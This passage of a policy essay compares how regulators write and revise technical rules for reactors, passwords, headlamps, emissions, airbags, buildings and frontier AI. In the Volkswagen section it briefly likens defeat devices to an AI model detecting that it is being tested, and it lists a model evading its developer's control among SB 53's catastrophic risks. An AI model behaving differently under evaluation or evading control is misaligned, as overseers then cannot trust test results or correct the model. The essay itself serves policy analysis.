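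A 2019 law, the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, led the NRC to write alternative licensing rules that would work for any type of reactor. The NRC published these rules, called Part 53, in the Federal Register on March 30, 2026, more than seven years after the law. They took effect on April 29, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Developers can use either Part 53 or the older Parts 50 and 52, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

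Under Part 53, a developer relies more on probabilistic risk assessment, which lists possible accidents and estimates how likely each is and how much harm it would do. This lets the NRC judge very different reactors on a common basis, although the calculated results depend on the quality of the data and assumptions. Nuclear Engineering International reports that developers of molten salt and gas-cooled reactors should no longer need many exemptions. NRC officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less, and application costs could fall by half.

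In the worked example, shortening the wait from four years to 18 months would raise the value from 34 to 43. Keeping the four-year wait but raising the odds of approval from 50 to 80 percent would raise it to 55. If Part 53 makes approval more predictable, that could matter more than the faster reviews.

The NRC has continued to change its rules. In July 2026 it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). In October it completed a smaller rule to address the lack of operating experience with new designs. Developers can now support a commercial application with test data from demonstration reactors run under the Department of Energy or the Department of War, but they must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety (NRC news release, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

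This history can't show how many reactors the older rules prevented, because light-water reactors were already ahead for other reasons and the cost of building any nuclear plant also discouraged developers. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in*, traced much of the light-water lead to the US Navy, which chose these reactors for submarines and paid for their early development. The case does show that a regulator can build one technology into its safety rules without banning the others, and then need years to write a neutral alternative. Part 53 has been in force for only seven months, less than half the time officials expect a review to take, so its effect on new reactors is still unknown.

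### Password rules

The National Bureau of Standards, which had sponsored Hemenway's report, later became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its best-known design rule concerned passwords. NIST published the final guidance in June 2004 as *Electronic Authentication Guideline*, though popular accounts usually date the rule to 2003, when Bill Burr of NIST worked on it.

The guidance began with a performance goal for federal agencies. At the lowest level of security, an attacker's chance of guessing a password during its lifetime could be no more than 1 in 1,024, and at the next level no more than 1 in 16,384. NIST had few real passwords to study, so it offered a rough way to estimate password strength in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs.

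One estimate assigned 18 bits of entropy to an eight-character password that a user had chosen freely. It added six bits if the system required capital letters and non-letter characters, and another six if the system rejected common words. By this estimate, the character requirement alone made a password 64 times as hard to guess. Many organizations adopted such requirements, which are design standards for the password, and often also required regular password changes, which is a procedure standard.

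People met the character requirement in predictable ways, such as capitalizing the first letter and adding a digit at the end. Weir and colleagues (2010) tried to crack passwords leaked from real websites and found that NIST's estimate was not a valid measure of security (*Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies by Attacking Large Sets of Revealed Passwords*). Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) studied regular password changes using old university accounts (*The Security of Modern Password Expiration*). For about 41 percent of the accounts they tested, someone who knew an old password could work out a later one within seconds.

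NIST reversed its advice in June 2017. *Digital Identity Guidelines* advised agencies not to require particular mixtures of characters or regular password changes, and to reject passwords known to be common or compromised. The 2025 edition prohibits both requirements, although a system must still require a new password if there is evidence that someone has stolen the old one.

The password case is weak evidence about lost inventions, because the 2004 guidance also covered other ways to prove identity, including hardware devices. It is better evidence of how long a design rule can last when it rests on an estimate that nobody has checked. NIST took 13 years to reverse the rule, even though this required no new factories or equipment.

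Similar rules elsewhere lasted longer. The payment card industry's 2022 security standard still required passwords to contain both letters and digits, five years after NIST advised against such requirements.

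## How performance rules fail

A regulator who requires a result instead of a particular device still has to decide how to test for that result, under what conditions, and what counts as a pass. A mistake in any of these decisions can keep out a better product or let in a dangerous one, even though makers are free to choose their own methods.

### A headlamp test written for two beams

An adaptive driving beam keeps the high beam on and dims only the parts that would dazzle other drivers. A camera detects the vehicles ahead, and software darkens those parts of the beam, either by moving a shade or by switching off some of the headlamp's light-emitting diodes. On an empty road the driver gets a full high beam, and in heavy traffic the result is much like an ordinary low beam.

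The US stopped requiring sealed-beam headlamps in 1983. Europe first allowed adaptive beams in 2006, but American carmakers could not offer them until 2022 because of the performance requirements in Standard 108. The standard defined a low beam as the one for meeting or closely following another vehicle, and a high beam as the one for other times. Each had its own table of minimum and maximum intensities.

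NHTSA explained in a 2018 proposal why an adaptive beam did not fit the headlamp standard. With another car ahead, the beam met the standard's definition of a low beam. But it was designed to give more light than a low beam wherever nobody was in the way, so it exceeded the low-beam maximum at some test points. A carmaker couldn't count the bright parts as high beam and the dark parts as low beam, because the standard prohibited using both at once except briefly, for signaling or switching.

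The limits made sense for lamps that could not detect other cars, because they capped the light in the directions where oncoming drivers would usually be, whether or not anyone was there. The test also measured a headlamp on its own in a laboratory, which can't show whether a camera will detect an approaching motorcycle. NHTSA therefore needed a new test to allow adaptive beams safely, since deleting a sentence from the rule would not have been enough.

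The law was also unclear for years. General Motors, Ford and Honda argued that adaptive beams should count as supplemental lighting, as Chrysler's Super Lite had. NHTSA first formally addressed the question in its 2018 proposal, where it tentatively disagreed because an adaptive beam would be the car's main source of light ahead. This uncertainty may have discouraged carmakers as much as a clear ban would have.

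### Nine years from petition to rule

Toyota petitioned NHTSA to allow adaptive beams on March 29, 2013. The agency published its proposal in October 2018 and the final rule on February 22, 2022, almost nine years after the petition. The earlier changes to Standard 108, from rectangular lamps to discharge lamps, had each taken about one or two years.

This time NHTSA also had to convert its laboratory limits into limits for a moving car and develop a track test. But the reports it cites on that research date from 2012 and 2015, so the research does not explain the three years that followed.

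Volkswagen petitioned for a temporary exemption in October 2016 to sell a limited number of cars with adaptive beams, and BMW did the same a year later. NHTSA denied both petitions in its *Notice of denial of petitions for a temporary exemption* on the day the final rule came out, because the rule had made exemptions unnecessary. Volkswagen had by then waited more than five years. A prompt exemption could have given NHTSA evidence from American roads while it was still writing the rule.

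European regulators test an adaptive beam by having an engineer drive the car on public roads and judge whether the light bothers anyone. NHTSA could not copy this method, because American law requires objective criteria. SAE published a more measurable test in 2016, and in 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to allow adaptive beams, defining them as beams that met the SAE test. NHTSA considered that test too easy, partly because it included no real curves, and interpreted the law as permitting stricter requirements.

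In NHTSA's test, a car approaches a stand that carries lamps from a popular vehicle, such as a 2018 Ford F-150 pickup, and light meters where another driver's eyes or mirrors would be. The test has eight scenarios, on straight and curved tracks. An oncoming driver may receive at most 3.1 lux at 15 to 30 meters, and the limit falls in steps to 0.3 lux beyond 120 meters. The 2018 proposal was much more elaborate and used real vehicles that could move. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, estimated that running every proposed scenario with all four types of vehicle would take 272 tests.

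### A clear test that few cars passed

Twelve carmakers, suppliers and other organizations, including IIHS, asked NHTSA to reconsider parts of the rule. Most said a headlamp could not pass both the laboratory test and the new track test. The difficulty was greatest on right-hand curves, where an oncoming car first appears on the side that American low beams light most brightly.

In SAE's example, a limit of 0.6 lux at 60 meters allows 0.6 × 60² = 2,160 candelas from the two headlamps together, or 1,080 from each. The laboratory test requires between 500 and 2,700 candelas from each lamp in the same direction, so the track test narrowed the allowed range to between 500 and 1,080.

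Ford reported that the headlamps of its 2021 F-150 produced 4.4 lux at the meter in a right-hand curve, where the limit was 1.8. Tilting them down by three inches reduced this to 1.1 lux but cut the driver's low-beam seeing distance on a straight road by 40.3 percent.

NHTSA refused all twelve petitions on December 30, 2024. It said that a gap of 580 candelas was wide enough to design for, and that carmakers need not tilt their lamps permanently because they could tilt a headlamp down only in curves or produce the adaptive beam from a lamp mounted lower on the car. This answers the claim that the two tests contradict each other, but does not show that the extra engineering is worth the cost.

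The new limits are stricter in places than those for ordinary headlamps. When NHTSA ran its test on three cars using only their low beams, a Ford Fusion passed every scenario, but a Lexus failed several and a Volvo exceeded the limits on right-hand curves. NHTSA argued that regulators should expect more of an adaptive beam because it can respond to the cars around it, while an ordinary low beam has to be a compromise for all traffic conditions. An adaptive system that misses a car can also shine something close to a high beam into the eyes of the other driver, who did not choose the headlamp.

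However, a strict test protects nobody from glare if carmakers respond by keeping their old headlamps, and drivers lose the extra visibility that new ones would provide. Reuters' *US agency to rewrite rules to address vehicle headlight glare* (2026) cites a 2025 IIHS study that found glare contributes to far fewer crashes than poor visibility does. This is a reason to give visibility more weight than NHTSA did, although it doesn't show how much glare a looser test would have allowed.

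Carlos Montes, who manages lighting systems at the electric-car maker Rivian, has worked under both approaches. In TechSpot's *US drivers are finally getting the adaptive headlights* (2026), he says the American rule has "a defined pass/fail benchmark that's clear for everybody" but is "much harder to engineer" for than rules that depend on individual judgment. Rivian, a small company that had to start from scratch, passed the American test before any of the large carmakers that already sold adaptive beams abroad, and introduced the feature in 2024. Motor1's *How Rivian Beat Everyone to Better Headlights* reports that three years after the rule, Rivian was still the only company selling adaptive beams in the United States.

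By September 2026 Tesla had joined Rivian in offering adaptive beams, and Audi, Volvo and Mercedes-Benz had announced them for 2027 models. Rivian has made them standard on its R2, which went on sale in June, according to Axios (2026). Some other American cars already had suitable headlamps but used them mainly for light shows as the driver approached or left. Audi, which had sold adaptive beams outside the United States since 2012, told The Autopian that American testing and certification requirements differed from those accepted globally.

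The new test may also be tied to current technology. Toyota and a trade association wanted the option of using real vehicles instead of stands, because newer systems can recognize a car by its other features, not only by its lights. NHTSA refused, saying that headlamps and taillamps are what all vehicles have in common. A future system that recognized vehicles mainly by their shape could therefore fail the test because it ignored a stand, which drivers don't encounter on the road. NHTSA had originally proposed using real vehicles but dropped them after the industry complained that the test was too complicated.

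On October 6, 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Moves to Modernize Outdated Vehicle Lighting Standards* announced a wider rewrite of Standard 108. The agency plans to reconsider its rules on glare, headlamp height and aim, light-emitting diodes, and replaceable bulbs, and to bring American requirements closer to international ones. The head of NHTSA said current standards "do not allow automakers to deploy the latest safety-improving lighting technologies". In Bomey's *U.S. moves to modernize headlight standards* (2026), IIHS engineer Matthew Brumbelow agreed that most existing headlight systems still can't be used in the United States.

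NHTSA will use negotiated rulemaking, in which a committee of affected groups helps draft the proposal, for the first time in more than 25 years for lighting. The committee will have up to 18 members from lighting makers, safety organizations, research institutions and engineering associations. The agency accepted comments and nominations until November 9. According to Mobility Engineering Tech's *WCX*, an agency considering this procedure must weigh whether a limited number of identifiable interests are affected, and whether it can form a balanced committee that is reasonably likely to agree in a fixed time. Headlamp makers are easy to identify, but drivers who suffer from glare are not an organized group, so the committee's balance will depend heavily on who represents them.

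### Diesel cars that recognized the laboratory

NHTSA's insistence on a repeatable test makes sense, because two laboratories should reach the same verdict on the same car. But a test that is always the same is easier to recognize. Volkswagen exploited this in its diesel cars, and AI developers face a related problem when a model can detect that it is being tested.

US law limited diesel cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. To check a new model, a laboratory put the car on rollers and ran it through a published schedule of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of installing software that tracked steering, speed, engine running time and air pressure. On rollers the wheels turn but nobody steers, and the car's speed follows the schedule almost exactly. The software ran the emission controls fully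 when the readings matched a test and reduced them on the road.

In *How They Did It*, Contag and colleagues (2017) examined the engine software and found how part of this worked. The program compared the distance the car had covered over time with stored curves that matched official test schedules. If the distance strayed from every curve, the program treated the car as being on the road.

Running the emission controls fully only in the laboratory saved fuel, fluid and wear on the equipment, and customers would notice the difference. Some of the company's cars caught nitrogen oxides in a trap that needed extra fuel to clean itself. Others neutralized the gases with a fluid that owners would have had to refill more often if the controls had run fully on the road.

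Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the gap between laboratory and road emissions by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson et al., 2014) reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit on laboratory rollers. A diesel car could generally meet the limit on the road, as a BMW X5 did except during some hilly rural driving.

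Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulators found that updated cars still emitted too much, and in September 2015 the company admitted using software to cheat emissions tests. It had sold nearly half a million of these diesels in the United States and about 11 million worldwide. Barrett and colleagues (2015) estimated that the excess emissions from the American cars would cause about 59 early deaths by the end of that year. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of the cost of buying back or repairing cars.

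The law had already banned such software, which it called a "defeat device". In 1998 seven makers of truck engines had settled claims that their engines also passed the federal test and then polluted more on the highway. The EPA therefore knew this could happen, but it still checked new cars mainly in the laboratory, where the ban was hard to enforce because a car with a defeat device would pass.

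Carmakers can also design a car to pass a test without programming it to detect the test. *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars* (Franco et al., 2014) compared road measurements of 15 diesel cars and found that they emitted, on average, about seven times the European limit for nitrogen oxides. European rules allowed a car to reduce its emission controls in some conditions to protect the engine. The official test covered only a narrow range of temperatures and speeds, so an engineer could design a car that ran clean in the test but polluted much more in other conditions.

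Europe began to require road emissions tests for new models in September 2017. Road tests are harder to game than laboratory tests but less precise, because traffic, weather and hills make each drive different. To allow for this, regulators at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road.

A regulator can also vary a test while keeping its criteria objective. NHTSA's headlamp test specifies ranges, such as a speed of 60 to 70 miles an hour or a curve with a radius of 210 to 250 meters, and a car must be able to pass at every value in the range. The manufacturer knows the limits but not the exact conditions that NHTSA will choose. This makes it harder to tune a car to a single run, though software could still recognize the test stand.

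### Airbags tuned to one dummy

Even an honest manufacturer can produce a dangerous product if the test represents the wrong people. Standard 208, NHTSA's rule on protecting people in crashes, required a test in which a car hit a solid barrier at up to 30 miles an hour with dummies in the front seats. Instruments in the dummies measured the forces on the head, chest and thighs. Each dummy represented a man of average size, about 5 feet 9 inches tall and 170 pounds, and the car had to protect the dummy even without a seat belt.

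Testing without belts was reasonable when NHTSA settled the requirement in 1984, because only about 14 percent of Americans wore them. But it made heavy demands on the airbag. An unbelted man keeps moving at 30 miles an hour while the car stops around him, so the bag has to fill in about a twentieth of a second and then absorb most of his energy of motion, which is

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

This comes to about 7,000 joules for a man of 78 kilograms and about 1,350, less than a fifth as much, for a three-year-old of 15 kilograms. An airbag powerful enough to stop the man could therefore hit a child far harder than necessary.

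The danger was greatest for anyone close to the airbag as it opened. A baby in a rear-facing seat had its head inches from the dashboard, and an unbelted child could slide forward when the driver braked before a crash. Short drivers often sat close to the steering wheel. None of these people resembled the test dummy, so a car could pass every required crash test and its airbag could still kill them in a minor collision.

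By 2008 NHTSA had attributed more than 290 deaths to airbags that opened in low-speed crashes. Most of the dead were passengers, and more than nine in ten of those passengers were infants or children. More than 80 percent of all the victims were unbelted or improperly secured, but the government had required bags that powerful in order to protect people who weren't wearing belts.

Airbags still saved far more people than they killed. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives in the United States through 2017. But Braver and colleagues (1997) found that airbags reduced deaths among front-seat passengers in frontal crashes by 18 percent overall while increasing the risk of death for children under 10 by 34 percent. A regulator who looked only at the overall figure would have concluded that the rule was working.

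Engineers had known since the 1970s that an airbag could injure a child who was too close to it. But testing for more kinds of people required more dummies, and by law those dummies had to give repeatable results. In a 1972 case, also brought by Chrysler, the Sixth Circuit had sent an earlier airbag rule back to the government because the rule did not specify the dummy precisely enough. A test using one well-understood dummy was easier to defend in court than a set of tests that covered everyone who might sit in a car.

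In March 1997 NHTSA temporarily allowed a less demanding test for unbelted dummies, and carmakers put weaker air bags in most of their 1998 models. *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* (Kahane 2006) found that the new bags greatly reduced the danger to children and preserved the benefit to adults. This suggests that the original bags had been stronger than most adults needed. About 61 percent of Americans were wearing seat belts by 1996, so the unbelted man the dummy represented had also become less typical.

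Congress ordered a permanent solution in 1998, and NHTSA issued the new rule in 2000. It added dummies representing a small woman, a six-year-old, a three-year-old and a one-year-old. It also lowered the top speed of the unbelted barrier test to 25 miles an hour, which cut the energy the bag had to absorb by about 31 percent. Carmakers could switch off the passenger bag when a sensor detected a child, or inflate it gently enough to do no serious harm. They phased in the changes between 2003 and 2006.

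NHTSA corrected the performance standard by adding cases to its test, and still let manufacturers choose the device. Each new case also made certification more expensive. NHTSA faced the same trade-off with adaptive headlamps, and dropped many of the test scenarios it had first proposed. The airbag deaths are a reason for regulators to be careful about which cases they drop, because people the test leaves out may have no other protection.

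### New Zealand's leaking homes

The headlamp, diesel and airbag tests gave a number that a laboratory could check, but New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 led to a building code that often set only a general aim. Local rules had previously specified many of the materials and methods a builder could use. The new code required roofs and outside walls to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness" or damage, but let builders do this in any way that worked.

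A builder could follow an official "acceptable solution", a detailed design that automatically satisfied the code, or propose something else. The local council or a private certifier then had to decide whether there were reasonable grounds to believe the building would comply. The government had not adopted a specific test for walls, so councils and certifiers had to judge from drawings and inspections whether a new kind of wall would still be dry many years later.

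Meanwhile, changes in home design and construction made this judgment harder. Many buyers wanted a Mediterranean look, with plaster-like walls, balconies and little or no roof overhang. Builders often fixed the outer sheets directly to the wooden frame, which left no gap for water to drain. In the mid-1990s, a change in timber standards let them use kiln-dried pine without preservative in the walls. Rain entered through cracks and badly sealed joints, the wood stayed wet, and the frames rotted out of sight.

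A headlamp that fails its test does so before the car goes on sale. In New Zealand, rotting walls could look sound for years, and by the time the owner found the damage, the company that built the house had often closed. Private certifiers had trouble keeping their insurance. The law could make one responsible party pay the whole claim if the others had no money, so much of the cost fell on councils and their taxpayers.

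In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a total cost of NZ$11.3 billion, or about NZ$270,000 a home. The number of homes was very uncertain, ranging from 22,000 to 89,000. At the same average cost, the total could have been between about NZ$6 billion and NZ$24 billion. The government later offered to pay a quarter of an owner's agreed repair costs, and participating councils would pay another quarter.

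May (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, blamed weak accountability. New Zealand's new system gave builders more freedom without ensuring that anyone would check the results or answer for them. As in Coglianese and Nash's railway example, the loose wording left much to individual judgment. Many of the people making those judgments lacked the information to judge well, and some certifiers depended for their income on the builders who hired them.

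The vague wording was probably only part of the cause. Leaks that might have been a nuisance caused structural damage because the timber was untreated, which a separate, quite specific standard allowed. Apartment buildings in coastal British Columbia also leaked on a large scale in the 1980s and 1990s, although Canada's building codes were more prescriptive at the time. A detailed rule can fail in the same way if its details don't suit the climate or builders follow them badly.

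New Zealand kept its performance-based code but replaced the 1991 Act in 2004. The new law created a licensing system for builders and designers and required councils to meet standards for their own building departments. The government also brought back treated timber for most wall frames and wrote a more detailed acceptable solution. Designers now score each wall on six risk factors, such as wind, height and roof overhang width, and a wall that scores high enough needs a drained gap behind its outer layer. Builders can still propose a different wall, and the government has published a test for showing that certain kinds of wall keep water out.

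## What current AI safety laws fix in place

New Zealand's 1991 building law gave builders an aim and let them choose the method. The main American and European laws on advanced AI give developers similar freedom. They require companies to plan for serious risks but specify almost nothing about how to build a model. China's national standard for AI services is far more detailed and even specifies how many answers a company should check by hand.

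The American and European laws apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Each law defines the term differently, usually by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

### The rules sorted by kind

The European Union's AI Act is binding. Its code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and China's standard, GB/T 45654-2025, since November 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These rules are too new to have a record of investment around them, so the last column below is a forecast.

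| Rule | Main kind | What it fixes | Who can change it | How long a change takes | What may build up around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Management-based, with a procedure standard for testing | Duties to test models and reduce serious risks; a compute threshold | The European Commission for the threshold, EU legislators for the rest | Three to six months for objections to a new threshold, after drafting | Testing firms, technical standards |
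| EU code of practice | Management-based | The contents of a company's safety framework and reports | The EU's AI Office, with outside experts and companies | The first code took about nine months to draft | Compliance staff, report formats |
| California SB 53 | Management-based | Topics for a published framework; reporting deadlines; a compute threshold | The state legislature | SB 53 took almost nine months from proposal to enactment | Published frameworks, reporting systems |
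| New York RAISE Act | Management-based | A published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | The state legislature | As long as a new act takes | Much the same as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Management-based, with audits | A yearly independent audit from 2028 | The state legislature | As long as a new act takes | An auditing trade |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Procedure standard with pass rates, plus a few design terms | Sample sizes, pass rates, a list of 31 risks | Two national standards bodies | About 18 months from published draft to taking effect | Question banks, keyword lists, human checkers |

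### Plans that companies write for themselves

SB 53 specifies what developers must document but leaves the choice of safety measures to them. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be one of the listed kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. A "large frontier developer", with over $500 million in yearly revenue, must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten matters, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft. The developer sets its own danger thresholds and chooses its own tests and safeguards.

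The company must then follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. It doesn't need anyone's approval to make a change. For example, a company that had promised to read its models' written reasoning could drop the promise by explaining why.

SB 53 is stronger than the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals because developers must follow their plans, but it seems weaker than the federal rules for meat plants, where inspectors can see the records. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill once required independent audits from 2030, but its supporters removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor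 can confirm that a company followed its plan, but judging whether the plan was any good takes more expertise. If the developer pays the auditor, Illinois may also face the problem New Zealand had with private certifiers, some of whom depended on the builders they were checking.

The EU Act goes a little further on testing. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them with standardized protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This is a procedure standard, but the procedure can change as the field does, and the article sets no pass mark. Under the code of practice, each company writes its own safety and security framework. A provider that doesn't follow the code can show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means.

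Neither law restricts a model's architecture, though the EU Act's documentation rules require the provider to describe it. SB 53 covers any "foundation model", meaning one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A network of a completely new design would meet that definition as easily as today's models do.

The definitions do assume some things about current technology. SB 53 refers to "model weights", the numbers that training adjusts, much as the vibration test in Standard 108 referred to filaments. Almost every AI model has weights, though, so this is unlikely to cause trouble soon. The word "model" may cause more. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that the EU Act regulates general-purpose models, while the danger may increasingly come from systems and agents built out of them. If a developer combined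 many narrow models into one capable system, it could have trouble saying which part the law covered. This would leave a gap in coverage, but it wouldn't stop the developer from building the system.

### China's sample sizes and pass rates

China's standard applies to companies that offer generative AI services to the public, whatever the size of the model. Its main text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), requires at least 90 percent of sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks. Eight concern national security, social order and what the standard calls socialist core values, and nine concern discrimination. The rest include commercial violations, such as infringing copyright, and harm to other people's rights. A company must also reject any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".

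An appendix sets out how to check all this:

| What the company checks | Sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by machine | At least 10% of all data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, by hand | At least 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
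| Answers to risky questions, by machine | At least 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

A model that refused everything would pass the second-to-last row and fail the last, so a company can't meet the standard just by making its model refuse more.

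The Chinese standard comes closer to a pure procedure standard than any other rule in this group, but unlike the made-up procedure standard for headlamps, it also sets a result. The test measures that result only roughly. With 1,000 questions, chance alone can move the score by about two percentage points either way, so a model whose true rate was 89 percent would reach 90 percent in about one test in six. The score also depends on the questions, which the company writes. Its question bank must have at least 2,000, with a minimum number for each risk, but two companies with equally safe models could get different scores because one wrote harder questions.

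The standard allows for changes in the content of its tests more than in the method. Companies should update their question banks at least once a month and their list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords at least once a week, but a person or a program still judges a model's answers to set questions. This method suits a chatbot but would reveal much less about an AI agent that spends hours working on a computer, because the agent might cause harm through an action rather than through anything it writes.

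A few of the terms are design requirements. If a model runs on a user's own device, the device must have a security module that reviews the model's output with technologies "such as keyword libraries", and the company must keep those libraries up to date. Companies must also separate, physically or logically, the environment in which they train a model from the one in which the public uses it, which prevents data leaks and improper access. This separation rule is the closest equivalent in any of the laws to the requirement that a headlamp be sealed. It assumes that a model finishes learning before the public uses it, so a model that kept learning from use would be hard to accommodate, even if it were safer.

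It is unclear how much the standard binds companies in practice. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, as does a catalogue entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025). The appendix is "for reference", although the main text relies on it for the test behind the 90 percent requirement. However, the standard's introduction links it to the filing and registration of AI services, which gives companies a practical reason to follow it. In *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, calls the sampling procedures rigorous but doubts that every company rushing to develop models will follow them.

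Companies including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, as the SAE's committees did for headlamps. The companies presumably chose tests they could carry out with the models they had.

### Training compute as a fixed dimension

The compute threshold is the closest parallel in Western AI law to the seven-inch diameter of a sealed beam, because it is a single physical quantity written into a statute. For an ordinary language model, researchers estimate it with a short formula:

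training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of words in its training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and four to adjust the model afterward. Caputo reports that leading models in early 2025 seemed to train on around 15 trillion tokens. With 400 billion parameters, such a model would need 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's.

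| Rule | Threshold | What counts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, revoked in January 2025) | 10²⁶ operations | Training the model | Reports to the federal government |
| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | 10²⁵ operations | All training before release, including fine-tuning and the making of artificial training data | A presumption that the model poses "systemic risk", with extra duties |
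| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | The developer is covered, with most duties reserved for those above $500 million in revenue |

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, together with a computing cost of more than $100 million. It set a separate, much lower cost threshold for models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the output of a frontier model. The final version reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

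Whether a model crosses these thresholds depends partly on its architecture, even though the thresholds don't specify one. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the model in the example had the same number of parameters but used only a tenth of them for each token, training it would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds.

A lamp of the wrong diameter was illegal to sell, but a model is legal on either side of the 10²⁶ compute threshold, which only determines which duties apply. As technology improved, the headlamp rule kept better lamps off the market, whereas an outdated compute threshold would more likely let dangerous models through without scrutiny. The threshold could still influence design if developers kept training compute just below it, as power plants under the 1977 scrubber rule bunched at exactly 90 percent. But under SB 53, developers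 who did this would avoid only some publishing and reporting, a small benefit compared with the value of a better model.

### Frontier models below the line

The gap became visible on December 4, 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports the same figure. That figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

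SB 53 may still cover Anthropic. The law applies to anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, so one model above the 10²⁶ threshold is enough, and Kaplan's statement was about most models, not all. A commenter replying to backslashN thought the company's largest models had probably exceeded 10²⁶. Anthropic's revenue is also well above $500 million. Most of its 2026 models could be below California's threshold but still above the EU's, which is a tenth as high.

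The effect on individual models is more serious. SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new *frontier model*, which the law defines by compute alone. A covered company could therefore release a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations without the report, even if it were more capable than an older model that needed one. A company that had never exceeded the compute threshold would have no duties under the framework rules, however rich it was or capable its models were.

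Better training methods will widen this gap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations to reach when California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ in December 2026.

Whether the threshold should therefore come down depends on its purpose. A legislature that wants to cover every model above a certain level of danger has to lower the threshold as methods improve, while one that wants to regulate only the few leading developers may have to raise it as they spend more. SB 53 contains both ideas. In its findings, the legislature says it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but also warns that such companies may one day pose catastrophic risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and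 colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, advises policymakers to state the outcome they want before they choose a threshold, which SB 53 didn't quite do.

### Why legislators still use compute

Compute has practical advantages as a legal threshold. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, so it can tell whether a law will apply. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, both of which outsiders can track. Caputo adds that compute has predicted capability fairly well and has kept regulation focused on a few rich companies, which can best afford the paperwork. A capability test would track the actual risk more closely, but the developer would learn the result only after building the model, and the test might be unreliable.

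SB 53 turns much the same advantages into criteria for any future definition. The state's Department of Technology must consider whether the definition is simple, whether developers could apply it before training, and whether outsiders could verify it. Kaplan's disclosure casts doubt on whether outsiders can verify compute. He also wrote that public estimates of the training compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. If specialists misjudge the compute used for some of the world's best-known models, a regulator will need the developer's own records.

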